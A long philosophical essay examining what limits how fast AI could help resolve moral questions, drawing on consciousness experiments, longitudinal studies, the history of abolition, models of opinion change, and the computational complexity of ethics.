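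People might not accept the right answer even if a reliable AI gave it to them. One reader of Bentham's Bulldog's essay *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026) predicted that a superintelligence will say that moral realism is false, and that philosophers like the author will refuse to believe it. The essay itself argues that the public probably wouldn't create a vast population with lives barely worth living, even if people learned that they ought to. It therefore proposes that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions. If there are no moral facts, the AIs should follow a compromise between the theories that people would hold after ideal reflection. For example, if 50 per cent of people would become totalists and 20 per cent critical-level theorists, each theory would get that share of the votes in an imaginary parliament.

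The proposal makes checking more important, because anyone who doesn't believe an AI's conclusion has even more reason not to let the AI act on it unasked. The essay lists several kinds of evidence that should come first, including signs that the AI has no hidden aims, a survey of whether professional philosophers consider it better than the best humans, and a record of good decisions in lower-stakes work such as running a company. A survey of philosophers is subject to the same doubts as the blind ratings. A record of running a company well would be good evidence of competence and perhaps of honesty, but it would be very little evidence about α. It would also take years to build, however fast the AI could think.

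## Evidence, experience and social change as limits on speed

Even a very fast AI might have to wait for some things, such as a track record. Answering some moral questions may require experiments, or people trying out new ways of living. A society may take generations to accept a good argument, and people who insist on judging the arguments themselves are limited by how fast they can read. If AI can't shorten one of these delays, then by Amdahl's law the whole process must take at least that long.

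Waiting for an experiment to finish also delays finding the answer, whereas when the public rejects a sound argument, somebody already has the answer and only agreement is delayed.

### An experiment on consciousness

When most of population C are digital beings, a totalist prefers C to A only if they are conscious. Theories of consciousness differ on whether they are. Integrated information theory (IIT) identifies consciousness with a network's ability to influence itself, and its supporters generally deny that an ordinary digital computer could be conscious, whatever program it ran. According to global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT), information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely among its parts, and a computer could presumably do something similar.

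Supporters of the two theories have tested them against each other in an adversarial collaboration, in which rivals agree beforehand on an experiment and on what each result would mean. The Allen Institute's *Landmark experiment sheds new light on the origins of consciousness* traces the project, known as Cogitate, to a workshop in 2018. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues published the plan in 2023 as *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*, and the results appeared in *Nature* in April 2025, seven years after the workshop.

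In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025), 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds at a time. The researchers measured blood flow in the brains of 120 participants and magnetic fields from the brains of 102. The other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls. Teams with no stake in either theory collected and analysed the data.

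| Question | IIT's prediction | GNWT's prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is information about the image? | Mainly at the back of the brain | At the front as well | Both regions distinguished faces from objects, but the front held little or nothing about which way a face was turned |
| What happens while the image lasts? | Steady activity at the back | A burst at the front when the image appears and another when it vanishes | Steady activity at some sites at the back; no second burst at the front |
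| Which regions synchronise? | Regions at the back, throughout | Front and back, briefly | Neither, on the agreed measure; another measure found brief links between front and back |

The results challenged both theories but refuted neither. Ferrante and colleagues gave no verdict, and pointed out that theorists could respond by changing their claims about the brain while keeping their theory's mathematical core. The neuroscientist Anil Seth told the Allen Institute that no single experiment was going to be decisive, because the theories have such different aims and the available methods are too coarse.

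The task itself took up little of the seven years. Judging by the number and length of the trials, each participant in a scanner spent just under an hour on it and each patient about half an hour, for a total of about 230 hours, or less than ten days. Collecting data from patients was harder to speed up, because researchers had to wait for hospitals to treat suitable people, and doctors chose where the electrodes went. Only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas needed to test IIT's prediction about synchrony, compared with 472 at the front of the brain. Including more hospitals could have shortened the wait for patients, and AI could presumably have shortened much of the planning and analysis.

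Better reasoning might also have produced a better experiment. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026) argue in *Beyond Cortical Signatures* that rival theories often make predictions about the same measurements, so a result can count against several theories without showing which is right. They found this by comparing the claims each theory is committed to, which an AI could do quickly. But one of the more decisive tests they describe requires a validated way to detect whether a person is aware of signals from inside her body without asking her. Nobody has one yet, and faster thinking would shorten only some of the steps needed to develop it and run the experiment.

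Simulation would help less in the study of consciousness than in most sciences. A perfect simulation of a human brain would claim to be conscious whichever theory was true, so its claim couldn't settle the dispute over whether it was conscious.

It's also unclear whether more experiments of this kind would settle the matter. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to test the same two theories in mice and non-human primates. But *Are grand theories of consciousness a load of cobblers?* (Highfield, 2026) reports that two senior researchers, Melvyn Goodale and Adrian Owen, think such theories have not proved useful. *Revisiting the neural correlates of consciousness* (The Transmitter, 2026) attributes the field's "current impasse" to the assumption that waking life is a stream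 of conscious representations. If a bad assumption is the problem, the delay is partly philosophical, and AI might shorten it after all.

This kind of delay postpones knowledge for both realists and anti-realists, but only for those whose choice depends on the result. A critical-level theorist with a threshold of 4 values C at −2,000 if the digital beings are conscious and at −200 if they aren't. She prefers A either way, so she has no reason to wait.

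### Studies that follow people for decades

Evidence about how whole lives go takes decades to collect. The Harvard Study of Adult Development has followed a group of men since 1938, because the surest way to learn how people will judge their lives in old age is to ask them when they are old. AI can analyse the records of such studies as soon as it gets them, so the delay mainly affects what we can learn about conditions nobody has lived in yet. It would still take about twenty years to find out how children raised in a new kind of society turn out.

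Running studies in parallel can stop such waits from adding up. Suppose ethicists need three twenty-year studies, and each of the first two has two possible results, which determine what to study next. Running the three in sequence takes sixty years. But there are only seven studies they could need: one for the first round, two for the second and four for the third. If they start all seven at once, they finish in twenty years. This more than doubles the cost, and it works only if they can describe the later studies in advance.

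Researchers could also look for early signs of the later outcome. If what children say at age five reliably predicted how satisfied they were at twenty-five, each new study would take five years. But researchers would first have to follow a group of children to age twenty-five to establish the link, and it might not hold in a very different society.

Simulated people who lived a hundred times as fast as we do would grow up in about ten weeks. But a simulation detailed enough to replace the study might contain conscious children, and the researchers would need to decide whether they may raise them in a society that could turn out badly. So they would need to work out whether simulated people can be conscious before they could save time this way.

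### Learning by living

John Stuart Mill thought that people should test ways of life by trying them: "the worth of different modes of life should be proved practically" (quoted in Lee, *Experiments in Living*).

Mill had been through such a test himself. From the age of three, his father gave him a strict education, much of it in the ideas of the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham, and at twenty he fell into a depression that Bentham's theory could not help him overcome. Schliesser (2024), in *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living*, describes how the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson treats Mill's life as an experiment that counted against Bentham's conception of the good. In her view, a conception of the good passes such a test only if it is compelling to the person who lives by it and explains both that person's crisis and their recovery.

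Mill came to believe that some goods are higher than others. If he was right, the people in C who live in simple bliss, without knowledge or friends, may deserve a welfare score closer to 2 than to 9. His experiment took about seventeen years, but someone who understood psychology better than his father did might have predicted the result, and his readers can learn of it in an afternoon. Billions of people have tried many ways of life, and an AI that could draw sound conclusions from their testimony might make some new experiments unnecessary. But testimony is hard to interpret. For example, Mill's depression may have had more to do with overwork than with Bentham's ideas.

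Larger experiments have similar problems. The industrialist Robert Owen ran the Scottish mill village of New Lanark on his own principles of housing, education and discipline. Drawing on more than twenty years of experience, he concluded that his principles were universal. According to Schliesser, Owen published no procedures or data, and taught the villagers his principles from an early age. Their approval would therefore have been poor evidence that the principles were right. Approval from villagers simulated by a language model would be poor evidence too, since they may approve of whatever the model has learned to approve of.

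*The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson, 2014) argues that people can improve their moral principles by testing them in practice, and are more likely to correct their biases if everyone affected helps to design and interpret the test. Her example is the end of slavery. Haiti, Jamaica and the United States all experimented with free labour, and the freed people's disputes over its terms shaped what others understood freedom to require. On this view, nobody could have worked out everything that was wrong with slavery, or what should replace it, before people had lived without it. One reader of Schliesser's essay takes the opposing view, objecting that experiments can only show how to achieve a goal and that people have to decide what is good beforehand.

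The philosopher Philip Kitcher also thinks people make moral progress by changing their practices, but not that it has to be slow. In *A method for moral progress* (2022), he treats it as progress away from present problems rather than towards a final state. His examples are the abolition of slavery, wider opportunities for women and the acceptance of same-sex love. According to Justice Everywhere's *A Conversation with Philip Kitcher about Moral Methodology and Moral Progress*, he considers all but the last of these changes unnecessarily slow, and proposes a method based on an ideal conversation that includes everyone's perspective. AI could speed up the conversation by interviewing millions of people at once and translating between them. People would still have to live with a new practice to find out whether it solved the problem and what new problems it caused. Since new problems can always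 arise, Kitcher's account gives no date for completing moral progress.

MacAskill suggests that AI might create new moral experiences, which could shorten some of this. A person might need only an hour in virtual reality to learn how pleasant life in C is. She would need much longer to learn whether she would come to miss knowledge and friends, because boredom and regret take time to develop.

Whether the need for lived experience delays moral knowledge therefore depends on one's view of ethics. If Anderson is right, people can't fully justify a moral principle until they have tried it. A realist who thinks reason alone can reveal moral truths may say that experience only helps people see what they could already have known, in which case better reasoning could replace experience.

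### A society held still

The long reflection would give people time for such experiments, but it might also make people worse at learning from the results. In *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, Larks (2022) argues that people reason well partly because they suffer for their mistakes. A firm that misunderstands its customers loses money, and engineering teaches habits of careful thought that people can apply to ethics. If humanity stopped growing and competing, ideas might spread because they were fun to believe or made the believer look good. A society without growth would also tend to fight over fixed resources, and people would invent moral arguments for why they deserved more.

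MacAskill suggests that migration could provide a check, because people's willingness to move to a society is evidence that life there is better for them. Larks replies that a society can be pleasant to live in because it exploits its neighbours. For example, it might have no children and rely on immigrants raised elsewhere. MacAskill also considers limiting the population of the largest countries so that none can dominate, which could prevent people from moving to the places they like best.

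MacAskill uses Aristotle's defence of slavery as an example of how a brilliant thinker can go badly wrong. In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Stocker accepts that Aristotle's circumstances may explain the mistake, but suspects that circumstances also explain what is best in great works. Thucydides wanted his history of the Peloponnesian War to last for ever, but he could not have written it without living through the war. Philosophers in a long reflection would have their own circumstances and, like Aristotle, might defend whatever their society depended on.

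If Larks is right, a longer pause might achieve little. Suppose a society that stands still makes moral progress at today's rate at first, and the rate halves every century. Even if the pause lasted for ever, it would produce only as much progress as 144 years at today's rate. After 500 years, 97 per cent of that progress would have happened, so most of MacAskill's 10,000 years would add little. The objection is therefore a reason to prefer a short reflection with a lot of AI labour to a long one without it.

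But the evidence for it is thin. Larks mentions Japan's centuries of isolation, which produced no great advance that Larks knows of, and argues that universities have lower standards of truth-seeking than businesses because universities can survive without higher ones. Neither example tests what a peaceful, prosperous and much better informed society would do. Larks also admits that the proposal may not prohibit economic growth, and Ord has since said that he and MacAskill would delay only radical steps. And competition does not reliably improve people's morals. Sugar was the most profitable plantation crop in Britain's West Indian colonies, and for a long time the market rewarded the people who used slaves to grow it.

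### From an argument to a law

In 1688, four settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, wrote a protest against slavery to their fellow Quakers. They argued that the golden rule applied to people whatever their colour. Quaker meetings referred the protest to higher meetings, and then set it aside. Britain's parliament voted to abolish slavery in most of the empire in 1833, 145 years later.

| Period | Length | What happened in Britain |
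|---|---|---|
| 1688–1787 | 99 years | Objections to slavery, but no national campaign |
| 1787–1807 | 20 years | An organised campaign, ending in abolition of the slave trade |
| 1807–1833 | 26 years | Further campaigning, ending in the act to abolish slavery |

Most of the delay came before the British abolition campaign, which the Sentience Institute dates to the founding of the Abolition Committee in 1787. The campaign then spread within a few years. HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) describes many pamphlets and petitions and a boycott of sugar grown by slaves, followed by a conservative backlash to the French Revolution that temporarily halted the movement. Activists in Britain and resistance by enslaved people revived it in the early nineteenth century.

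People do not seem to have needed 145 years to understand the argument. Every Christian in 1688 knew the golden rule, and enslaved people knew that something was wrong without the Quaker protest. A realist who thinks the protest was sound can say that some people knew the answer throughout, while others took that long to accept it and act on it. An anti-realist can say much the same if the slaveholders' own principles, applied consistently, already condemned slavery.

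The delay also wasn't 145 years everywhere. Pennsylvania passed a law for gradual abolition in 1780, after 92 years, and Brazil abolished slavery in 1888, after 200. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the historian Christopher Brown argues that the timing of the British campaign was largely due to the American Revolution and its aftermath, which created the conditions in which a small group came together and chose to campaign against the slave trade. 80,000 Hours interviewed him about whether abolition was inevitable as Britain industrialised. If it was not, the same argument might have succeeded decades earlier or failed for much longer, and we can't use its history to predict how long the next moral reform will take.

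AI could have helped the Germantown settlers spread their argument, answer objections and find supporters. It would have helped less against people who made money from slavery and had votes in parliament. Plantation owners could also have used AI to write pamphlets defending slavery.

### How people's opinions change

A society's opinions can change because people change their minds, or because people die and a generation with different opinions replaces them. Suppose the population is steady, everyone lives to eighty, nobody changes their mind after the age of twenty, and from now on all new adults accept a certain argument. Its supporters become a majority of adults after 30 years and reach 95 per cent after 57. AI can't speed up this process, because it depends on how long people live.

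*Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (2020), by the sociologists Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey, tested whether people keep revising their beliefs or have settled dispositions. It compared the two models on 183 attitudes and behaviours from the General Social Survey, in which the same Americans answered the same questions several times between 2006 and 2014. If people keep revising their beliefs, a change between two interviews should usually last, whereas people with settled dispositions should tend to drift back to where they started. The results fitted settled dispositions better, and most changes were temporary or due to measurement error. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger people, and on high-profile issues and public behaviour.

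That supports the idea that some moral change has to wait for new generations, but the survey recorded people living ordinary lives, and hardly any of them would have spent months studying arguments against their views with a patient and knowledgeable tutor. John Newton, a slave trader who became a clergyman, shows that even deep convictions can change. The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* notes that he was deeply religious and had no moral scruples about the trade at the time, and that he looked back on it with horror only later in life, after abolitionists had begun to challenge it seriously.

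How fast opinion changes may also depend on the kind of arguments that support a position. *The connection between moral positions and moral arguments drives opinion change* (Strimling et al., 2019) starts from the finding that liberals respond mainly to arguments about harm and fairness, while conservatives also respond to arguments about loyalty, authority and purity. Since arguments about harm and fairness can persuade both groups, a position that has better arguments of this kind than the opposing position should gain support in both, and a larger advantage should make the change faster. This prediction fitted 44 years of American polling on 74 moral issues well, and helps explain why opinion on gay rights changed so quickly.

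In a simplified model, AI-assisted debate could speed up a change in opinion without altering the level of support a view eventually reaches. Suppose that each year 4 per cent of a view's opponents hear an argument that converts them, and 1 per cent of its supporters hear one that converts them back. Support will approach 80 per cent, because at that point as many people leave as join. Starting from 10 per cent, support takes about 17 years to reach a majority. If AI doubles the number of arguments everyone hears, it takes about eight years, and support still approaches 80 per cent. If the arguments on both sides are equally persuasive, support approaches 50 per cent and never reaches a majority, however many arguments people hear.

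The dispute about α may be closer to that last case. A critical-level theorist doesn't claim that creating C would harm its inhabitants, and a totalist who regrets not creating them can't name anyone who was treated unfairly. Both sides would have to rely on other arguments, which the model predicts will persuade fewer people. An AI might find a way to present one side's case in terms of harm or fairness, but the model predicts only which views become popular, not which are right.

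Longer lives might make it easier to wait for agreement but also make the wait much longer. Stocker suggests that people might only sustain a very long reflection if they lived long enough to see it end. But if they lived for 1,000 years and kept the opinions they had at twenty, a view that all new adults accepted would take 490 years to win a majority, instead of 30.

These delays slow agreement on the right values, not their discovery, unless one defines the right values as those a society actually comes to accept. The delays matter to a planner who needs public consent before creating A or C, but not to one who only needs to know α.

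### People as judges

MacAskill proposed in 2018 that AI should supply arguments while people keep the final judgement, which would deliberately add a delay. Although MacAskill is sympathetic to moral realism, MichaelA records him saying that it would be "quite a reckless thing to do" to tell AI systems to work out what is right and then do it.

Suppose it takes a person 40 hours to understand the case for some value of α. At two hours a week, she needs 20 weeks. If there are ten rounds of objections and replies, and each takes as long to study as the first, she needs just under four years. Since everyone can read at the same time, the total time depends on the number of rounds and how much time people will give to each one. A panel of 1,000 people studying full time could get through the same ten rounds in ten weeks, but everyone else would have to trust the panel.

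AI tutors could reduce the number of rounds by answering people's objections as they arise. But tutors can also influence the result. In a comment on Larks's post, Lukas Gloor, who has written about how people might set up such a reflection, points out that even an assistant designed to be neutral has to choose how to word its advice, and that the order in which people learn things can affect their conclusions. To guard against this, different groups could use different tutors and encounter the arguments in different orders. This needs more people and more AI but no more calendar time, since the groups can work in parallel.

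Gloor also thinks a protected period of reflection might change people's values for reasons unrelated to arguments. Many people become committed altruists because they see urgent problems around them. If humanity has already solved or suspended those problems, fewer people may do so. He considers this neither good nor bad in itself, but it means people who reflect under ideal conditions might reach different conclusions from those who reflect in the world as it is.

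A more drastic way to save time is to improve the people doing the reflecting. MacAskill imagined people in the long reflection being better informed and perhaps intellectually augmented. Someone who thought a hundred times as fast could do four years of study in about two weeks. Stocker objects that one of the main questions the reflection is supposed to answer is whether people should alter themselves in this way.

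If AI systems already have the right answer, human deliberation only delays people in accepting it and acting on it, but it may also produce knowledge. MichaelA quotes MacAskill as saying he would hope that well-informed people with vast amounts of time would converge on the correct moral view, if there is one, and that if they did not, he would become more suspicious of the idea that there is a fact of the matter. On his account, whether people converge is evidence about moral realism, and an AI that just gave its answer would not supply that evidence.

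### Calculating the result instead

An AI might be able to predict the outcome of this deliberation without anyone carrying it out. A commenter known as steven0461 has argued that this would make the long reflection unnecessary. To protect humanity's reflection, an intelligence would have to prevent influences that distort it and allow those that improve it. According to this argument, an intelligence that could tell the difference would already understand human values well enough to calculate much of the final answer, using many shortcuts instead of letting the reflection run in real time.

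The commenter imagines someone who complains that he has less influence on the debate just because he hates posting on Facebook. If the AI corrects every unfairness of this kind, it ends up deciding how the debate goes, and the people in it are like actors in a play. If it doesn't, some arbitrary feature of the debate may determine humanity's future.

This argument gives good reason to doubt that anyone could protect a reflection for thousands of years without shaping its outcome, but it is weaker support for the claim that the outcome would be easy to calculate. An AI might prevent bribery, threats and lies while having little idea what people would conclude about α. The argument is strongest in borderline cases like the Facebook complaint, where deciding what is fair already requires a moral judgement.

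Stocker cites an estimate that all the people who have ever lived have performed about 10^36 mental operations in total, and that a computer the size of a planet could perform 10^42 per second. Such a computer could repeat all of that thought in a millionth of a second, so if moral philosophy is purely a matter of computation, working out the right values might take only days. Stocker thinks pure mathematics probably is purely a matter of computation, but he is less sure about philosophy. He also points out that people would first have to build the computer, and might do something irreversible in the meantime.

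Simulating the centuries of debate would save calendar time in the outside world. But if the AI has to simulate people in enough detail that they are conscious, they would live through those centuries and still have to do the thinking, and some of them would suffer.

How useful the calculation is depends on what people want from it. A realist might prefer an AI that looked for moral truths directly, since the conclusion people would reach could be wrong. For an anti-realist who defines the right values as the values people would reach after idealised reflection, an accurate prediction would provide knowledge of the right values long before anyone agreed with them. Someone who thinks people must reach the conclusion themselves would not accept a prediction instead. Announcing the prediction could also make it false, because people who hear it may conclude something else. To avoid this, the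 AI would have to find a prediction that stayed true after people heard it, and there might be several of these or none.

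## Whether moral questions have a maximum difficulty

Nobody knows whether there is a limit to how much computing an AI would need to calculate the outcome of humanity's reflection. Cotton-Barratt's formula for problems of unknown difficulty simply assumes a maximum. Computer scientists have precise measures of how hard a problem is, and a few philosophers have tried to apply them to ethics.

### How hard moral theories are to apply

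Computer scientists call a problem tractable if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. They call it intractable if the number of steps doubles with every added item, because even fairly small cases can then take longer than anyone can wait. *On the computational complexity of ethics* (Stenseke, 2024) applies this distinction to problems drawn from consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics.

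Stenseke's simplest problems come from consequentialism. Suppose a planner designing a space settlement has 60 possible policies. To isolate the problem of choosing, he would give her an oracle, an imaginary device that instantly reports how good the result of any choice would be. If she can adopt only one policy, she asks the oracle 60 questions and picks the best. If she can adopt one or two, she asks 1,830. But if she can adopt any combination, and policies can help or undermine one another, she has to check all 2^60 − 1 combinations, or about a billion billion. At a billion questions a second, this takes 37 years, and each further policy doubles the time. If the order in which she introduces the policies also matters, even 20 policies would take about 210 years.

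Real planners have no oracle, so they also have to work out what their choices would lead to, which involves several classes of hard problem. A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class NP if a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "yes", as it can check a completed sudoku. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, and most computer scientists believe no method solves such problems quickly in all cases. The class PSPACE contains every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes, and its hardest problems are probably harder than anything in NP. A problem is undecidable if no single program gives the right answer in every case.

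| Theory | Task | How hard it is |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism | Choosing the best single action, given the value of each | Tractable |
| Consequentialism | Working out how probable an outcome is from a network of causes | NP-hard, even approximately |
| Consequentialism | Planning for a limited period with incomplete information | Among the hardest problems in PSPACE |
| Consequentialism | The same, with no end date | Undecidable |
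| Deontology | Finding rules that nobody gains by breaking and that give the greatest joint benefit | NP-hard |
| Deontology | Checking whether statements are consistent in one rich logic of agency and obligation | Undecidable |
| Virtue ethics | Learning to recognise a trait from examples | Tractable or NP-hard, depending on the kind of pattern |

Some rules take much less computation to follow. If a planner applies the Golden Rule to 100 possible actions by checking each against ten preferences of each of 1,000 people, that takes only a million checks. In a study by Lindner and colleagues that Stenseke cites, the time needed to check a plan against deontological rules grew in proportion to the size of the problem, while checking it against utilitarianism was among the hardest problems in PSPACE. But the Golden Rule takes this little computation only if the planner already knows everyone's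 preferences, and Stenseke rejects the common view that deontology is always easier to compute.

He concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. A perfect machine in this sense would have to find the best option in every case, including the hardest. His conclusion assumes that NP-hard problems have no fast solution and that no computer can be dramatically faster than the standard theoretical model.

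The planner's search takes 37 years because the oracle's answers might follow no pattern at all. If no policy affected any other, she could judge each one separately with 60 questions. If the policies fell into twelve groups of five and interacted only within their group, she would need 12 × 31, or 372. Real policies probably interact more than that, but seldom without any pattern. Networks of causes are similar, since working out probabilities is NP-hard in general but quick when the causes form a simple chain. And small problems are easy whatever class they belong to: in the trolley case, Abe has two options. (The labels can mislead in the other direction too. If the number of steps grows as the hundredth power of a problem's size, the problem counts as tractable, though no computer could solve it for ten items.)

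### The cost of finding the right theory

A totalist and a critical-level theorist could describe the same 60 policies to the oracle and get different answers, because the value of an outcome depends on α. Stenseke takes the moral theory as given. He considers analysing the general problem of how to be moral, but finds it hard to see how anyone could state that problem precisely enough. His results therefore measure how hard it is to apply a theory, and finding the right one could be much easier or much harder. A planner who knew for certain that α is zero would still face a 37-year search. A planner who didn't know α but had unlimited computing power could complete the search at once for every possible value, and still not know which result to use.

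One of the formulas he discusses, from the theory of machine learning, helps to separate these costs:

number of examples = (1/ε) × ln(H/δ).

With this many examples, a learner choosing among H candidate rules, one of which is correct, has at most a probability δ of picking a rule that is wrong in more than a fraction ε of cases. If α is one of the 1,001 values from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.01, and ε and δ are both 5 per cent, the learner needs about 200 pairs of populations, each correctly labelled to show which population is better. An ordinary laptop could then find a suitable α in well under a second. But nobody can supply the labels without already knowing a good deal about α. Stenseke similarly thinks that, in moral machine learning generally, the computing is less of a problem than justifying the assumptions the learner starts from.

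The two tasks overlap, because philosophers test theories by applying them, but they can choose cases where applying them is easy. With a threshold of 4, for example, it takes one subtraction and one multiplication to work out that population C is worth −2,000, but it is hard to decide whether to believe that result.

### The halting problem

Passamonti (2024) argues in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* for a limit that no increase in computing power could remove. The argument rests on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can correctly predict, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop or run for ever. Given any supposed predictor, we can write a new program that applies the predictor to the new program's own code and does the opposite of what it predicts. The new program runs for ever if the prediction is "stops", and stops if the prediction is "runs for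 ever". The predictor is wrong about this program either way, so it doesn't work for every program.

Passamonti applies the theorem to AI systems that have learned their moral principles from data. He treats a moral question as a request to determine whether an action has some moral property and is consistent with the system's earlier commitments. In his example, a military drone is flying to destroy aircraft at an enemy base. It is committed to destroying military targets, minimising collateral damage and respecting international law. When civilians gather near the aircraft, the drone has to reconsider. If its program never finishes doing so, the drone will strike the base without having decided to. Ruling this out would require what Passamonti calls a Moral Checking Machine, which could determine beforehand whether the drone will reach a decision. He argues that Turing's theorem makes such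 a machine impossible. Since he also holds that a moral agent must be able to decide in all circumstances and in time, he concludes that the drone is not a moral agent.

An engineer could give this drone a timer that aborts the mission if the program hasn't finished within ten seconds. The engineer could then prove that the drone would always stop calculating, because the proof would concern one program with a timer and not every possible program. Passamonti might answer that a drone that aborts because it ran out of time has not made a moral judgement. But the same could be true of a human officer under pressure, and Passamonti assumes that a human operator would always decide.

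Passamonti also misstates the theorem. He writes as if, given one machine and one input, nobody could build another machine that predicts whether the first will find an answer. But for a single case some program always predicts correctly, because either a program that prints "it will stop" or one that prints "it will not" is right. Likewise, if there is a fact about whether C is better than A, either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" gives the correct answer. We don't know which to trust, but Turing's theorem doesn't prevent us from finding out. It rules out a single procedure for all cases, so people might still be able to answer any particular question they care about. Passamonti concedes some of this when he says that not every decision the drone makes has to be incomputable.

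Turing's theorem does bear on maximum difficulty in another way. Only finitely many programs of a given length eventually stop, so their running times have a maximum. But no program can calculate an upper limit on this maximum for every length. If one could, we could solve the halting problem by running any program up to the limit for its length and checking whether it had stopped.

The maximum also grows extremely fast with size. For Turing machines, a very simple kind of theoretical computer, mathematicians measure size by the number of internal states. An online collaboration proved in 2024 that, among two-symbol machines with five states that eventually stop when given no input, the slowest takes 47,176,870 steps. With six states, at least one machine stops only after more than 10 to the power of 10 to the power of 10 steps, and so on up to fifteen tens.

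Some moral questions are difficult in the same way. Suppose a device will kill a million happy people if a certain program ever stops, and dismantling the device would kill one person. For a totalist, whether to dismantle it depends on whether the program stops, and there is a question like this for every program. So on totalism, no general formula can give an upper limit on the work needed to answer moral questions of a given length. But this work is part of applying the theory, and it comes from cases that nobody is likely to face.

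### Getting a limit from a definition

Some anti-realists have a much more direct argument for a limit. If the right answer is by definition what a certain process of reflection would conclude, then one way to find the answer is to run the process. Finding the answer therefore can't require more work than running the process, and there may be quicker ways.

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a definition of this kind in *A Formalization of Indirect Normativity* (2012). He wanted to specify a goal for a powerful AI without first working out what is valuable. His proposal starts with a precise mathematical description of one person's mind. It then describes an imaginary setting in which this person has an enormous amount of time and computing power to think before writing down a goal. The AI's goal is whatever she would write. Nobody has to simulate this. Her answer is a fixed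 mathematical fact, like a distant digit of pi, and the AI can reason about what it is likely to be without calculating it in full.

Christiano's imaginary setting is far too large for any real computer to simulate, but a smaller one gives a usable limit on difficulty. Suppose the right value of α is whatever 1,000 simulated people would agree on after thinking together for 1,000 years, with a majority vote at the end if they still disagree. If simulating a brain takes 10^15 operations a second, simulating these million person-years takes about 3 × 10^28 operations. A computer that performed 10^20 operations a second could finish in ten years. Under this definition, finding α can't take more computation than the simulation does.

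The limit comes entirely from the deadline. Suppose the simulated people conclude in year 1,000 that α is zero, but would have found a flaw in their argument in year 1,001 and changed their answer to 4. The definition still makes zero the right answer. Extending the deadline to 2,000 years doubles the work and leaves the same problem at the new date. We could instead define the right answer as the one they would eventually settle on for good, but that removes the limit along with the arbitrary date. People who have agreed on zero for a thousand years might still change their minds in the next century, and nothing they observe could show that their current answer is final. An anti-realist who wants a guaranteed maximum therefore has to accept a cut-off, even though later thinking might have overturned the answer reached by then.

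For a moral realist, the same calculation limits only the cost of learning what the simulated people would believe.

### Choosing the process

The definition also has to specify one way of idealising a person out of many. One could give her more facts, more intelligence, or a thousand years of conversation with copies of herself. In *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith objects that different ways of idealising a person may lead to different values, and that nothing seems to make one of them the correct way.

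A commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* describes someone who plans to solve ethics by first learning a lot of facts. She has to learn them in some order, and everything she learns changes her and so affects how she sees whatever comes next. Even with perfect memory and enormous intelligence, the order might keep her from giving every idea a fair hearing, and it isn't clear what a fair hearing would be.

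Ten arguments can come in 3,628,800 different orders. If each order needed its own ten-year simulation, one computer would take 36 million years to run them. But a random sample of 1,000 orders would be enough to estimate how often each conclusion came up, to within about three percentage points. Path dependence therefore needn't remove the limit on how much computing is needed, but it makes the result harder to use. If 60 per cent of the simulations ended with α at zero and 40 per cent with α at 4, running more would make those percentages more precise, but we still wouldn't know which group to believe.

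Another commenter, a moral anti-realist, is not much troubled by this. If the process is underspecified, she can specify it herself, and she sees deciding what sort of reflection to trust as part of deciding what sort of person to be. But she expects to have to think hard about what the process should look like, and she has to do that thinking before the process can start, so the effort of running the process doesn't include it. She could leave the choice to an earlier round of reflection, but then she would have to choose the process for that round.

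The first commenter also thinks that any process a person chooses is only a proxy for what she really values, and compares using one to factoring a very large number. You might search for a hundred years by the best method you know and find only the factors 2 and 7. If someone then tells you another factor, you can check it and see that your method missed something important. But if he next hypnotises you into believing that the factors are 2 and 2, he has made your answer worse, so a good method must also distinguish helpful information from harmful. The reply is that a number has the same prime factors whatever method anyone uses, whereas for an anti-realist of this kind the result of the process is the goal, and there is no further fact to miss.

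That reply is correct under the definition, but few people would stick to the definition in practice. If the simulated people said that slavery was fine, most anti-realists would conclude that the simulation had gone wrong. They would be judging the result by their present values, and they would have to do some moral thinking themselves to fix the simulation. The guaranteed limit holds only for someone willing to accept any result.

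### Simulations of reflective equilibrium

Philosophers have built very small computer models of reflection. In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (2021), Claus Beisbart, Gregor Betz and Georg Brun represent a person's views as a set of commitments, which are sentences she accepts or rejects, and a theory meant to explain them. The model scores each combination of commitments and theory on how well the theory accounts for the commitments, how systematic the theory is, and how closely the commitments match her initial ones. It adjusts the theory to fit the commitments, then the commitments to fit the theory, and repeats until neither changes.

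Reflection of this kind has to end, because there are only finitely many combinations of commitments and every change raises the score, so no combination can recur. If a person can accept, reject or leave open each of four sentences, there are 3^4, or 81, possible combinations. With 100 sentences there are about 5 × 10^47, too many for the guarantee to help anyone who has to search through them all.

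Parfit's argument for the repugnant conclusion shows why the end point may not be unique. Someone who accepts its three premises but rejects its conclusion has four inconsistent commitments, and giving up any one of them restores consistency. A totalist accepts the conclusion, a critical-level theorist rejects the first step, and a few philosophers reject the premise that links the two steps. All of them keep three of the four commitments, so we can't choose between them by faithfulness to those commitments alone. The choice then depends on how systematic the resulting theories are and how much weight we give to that.

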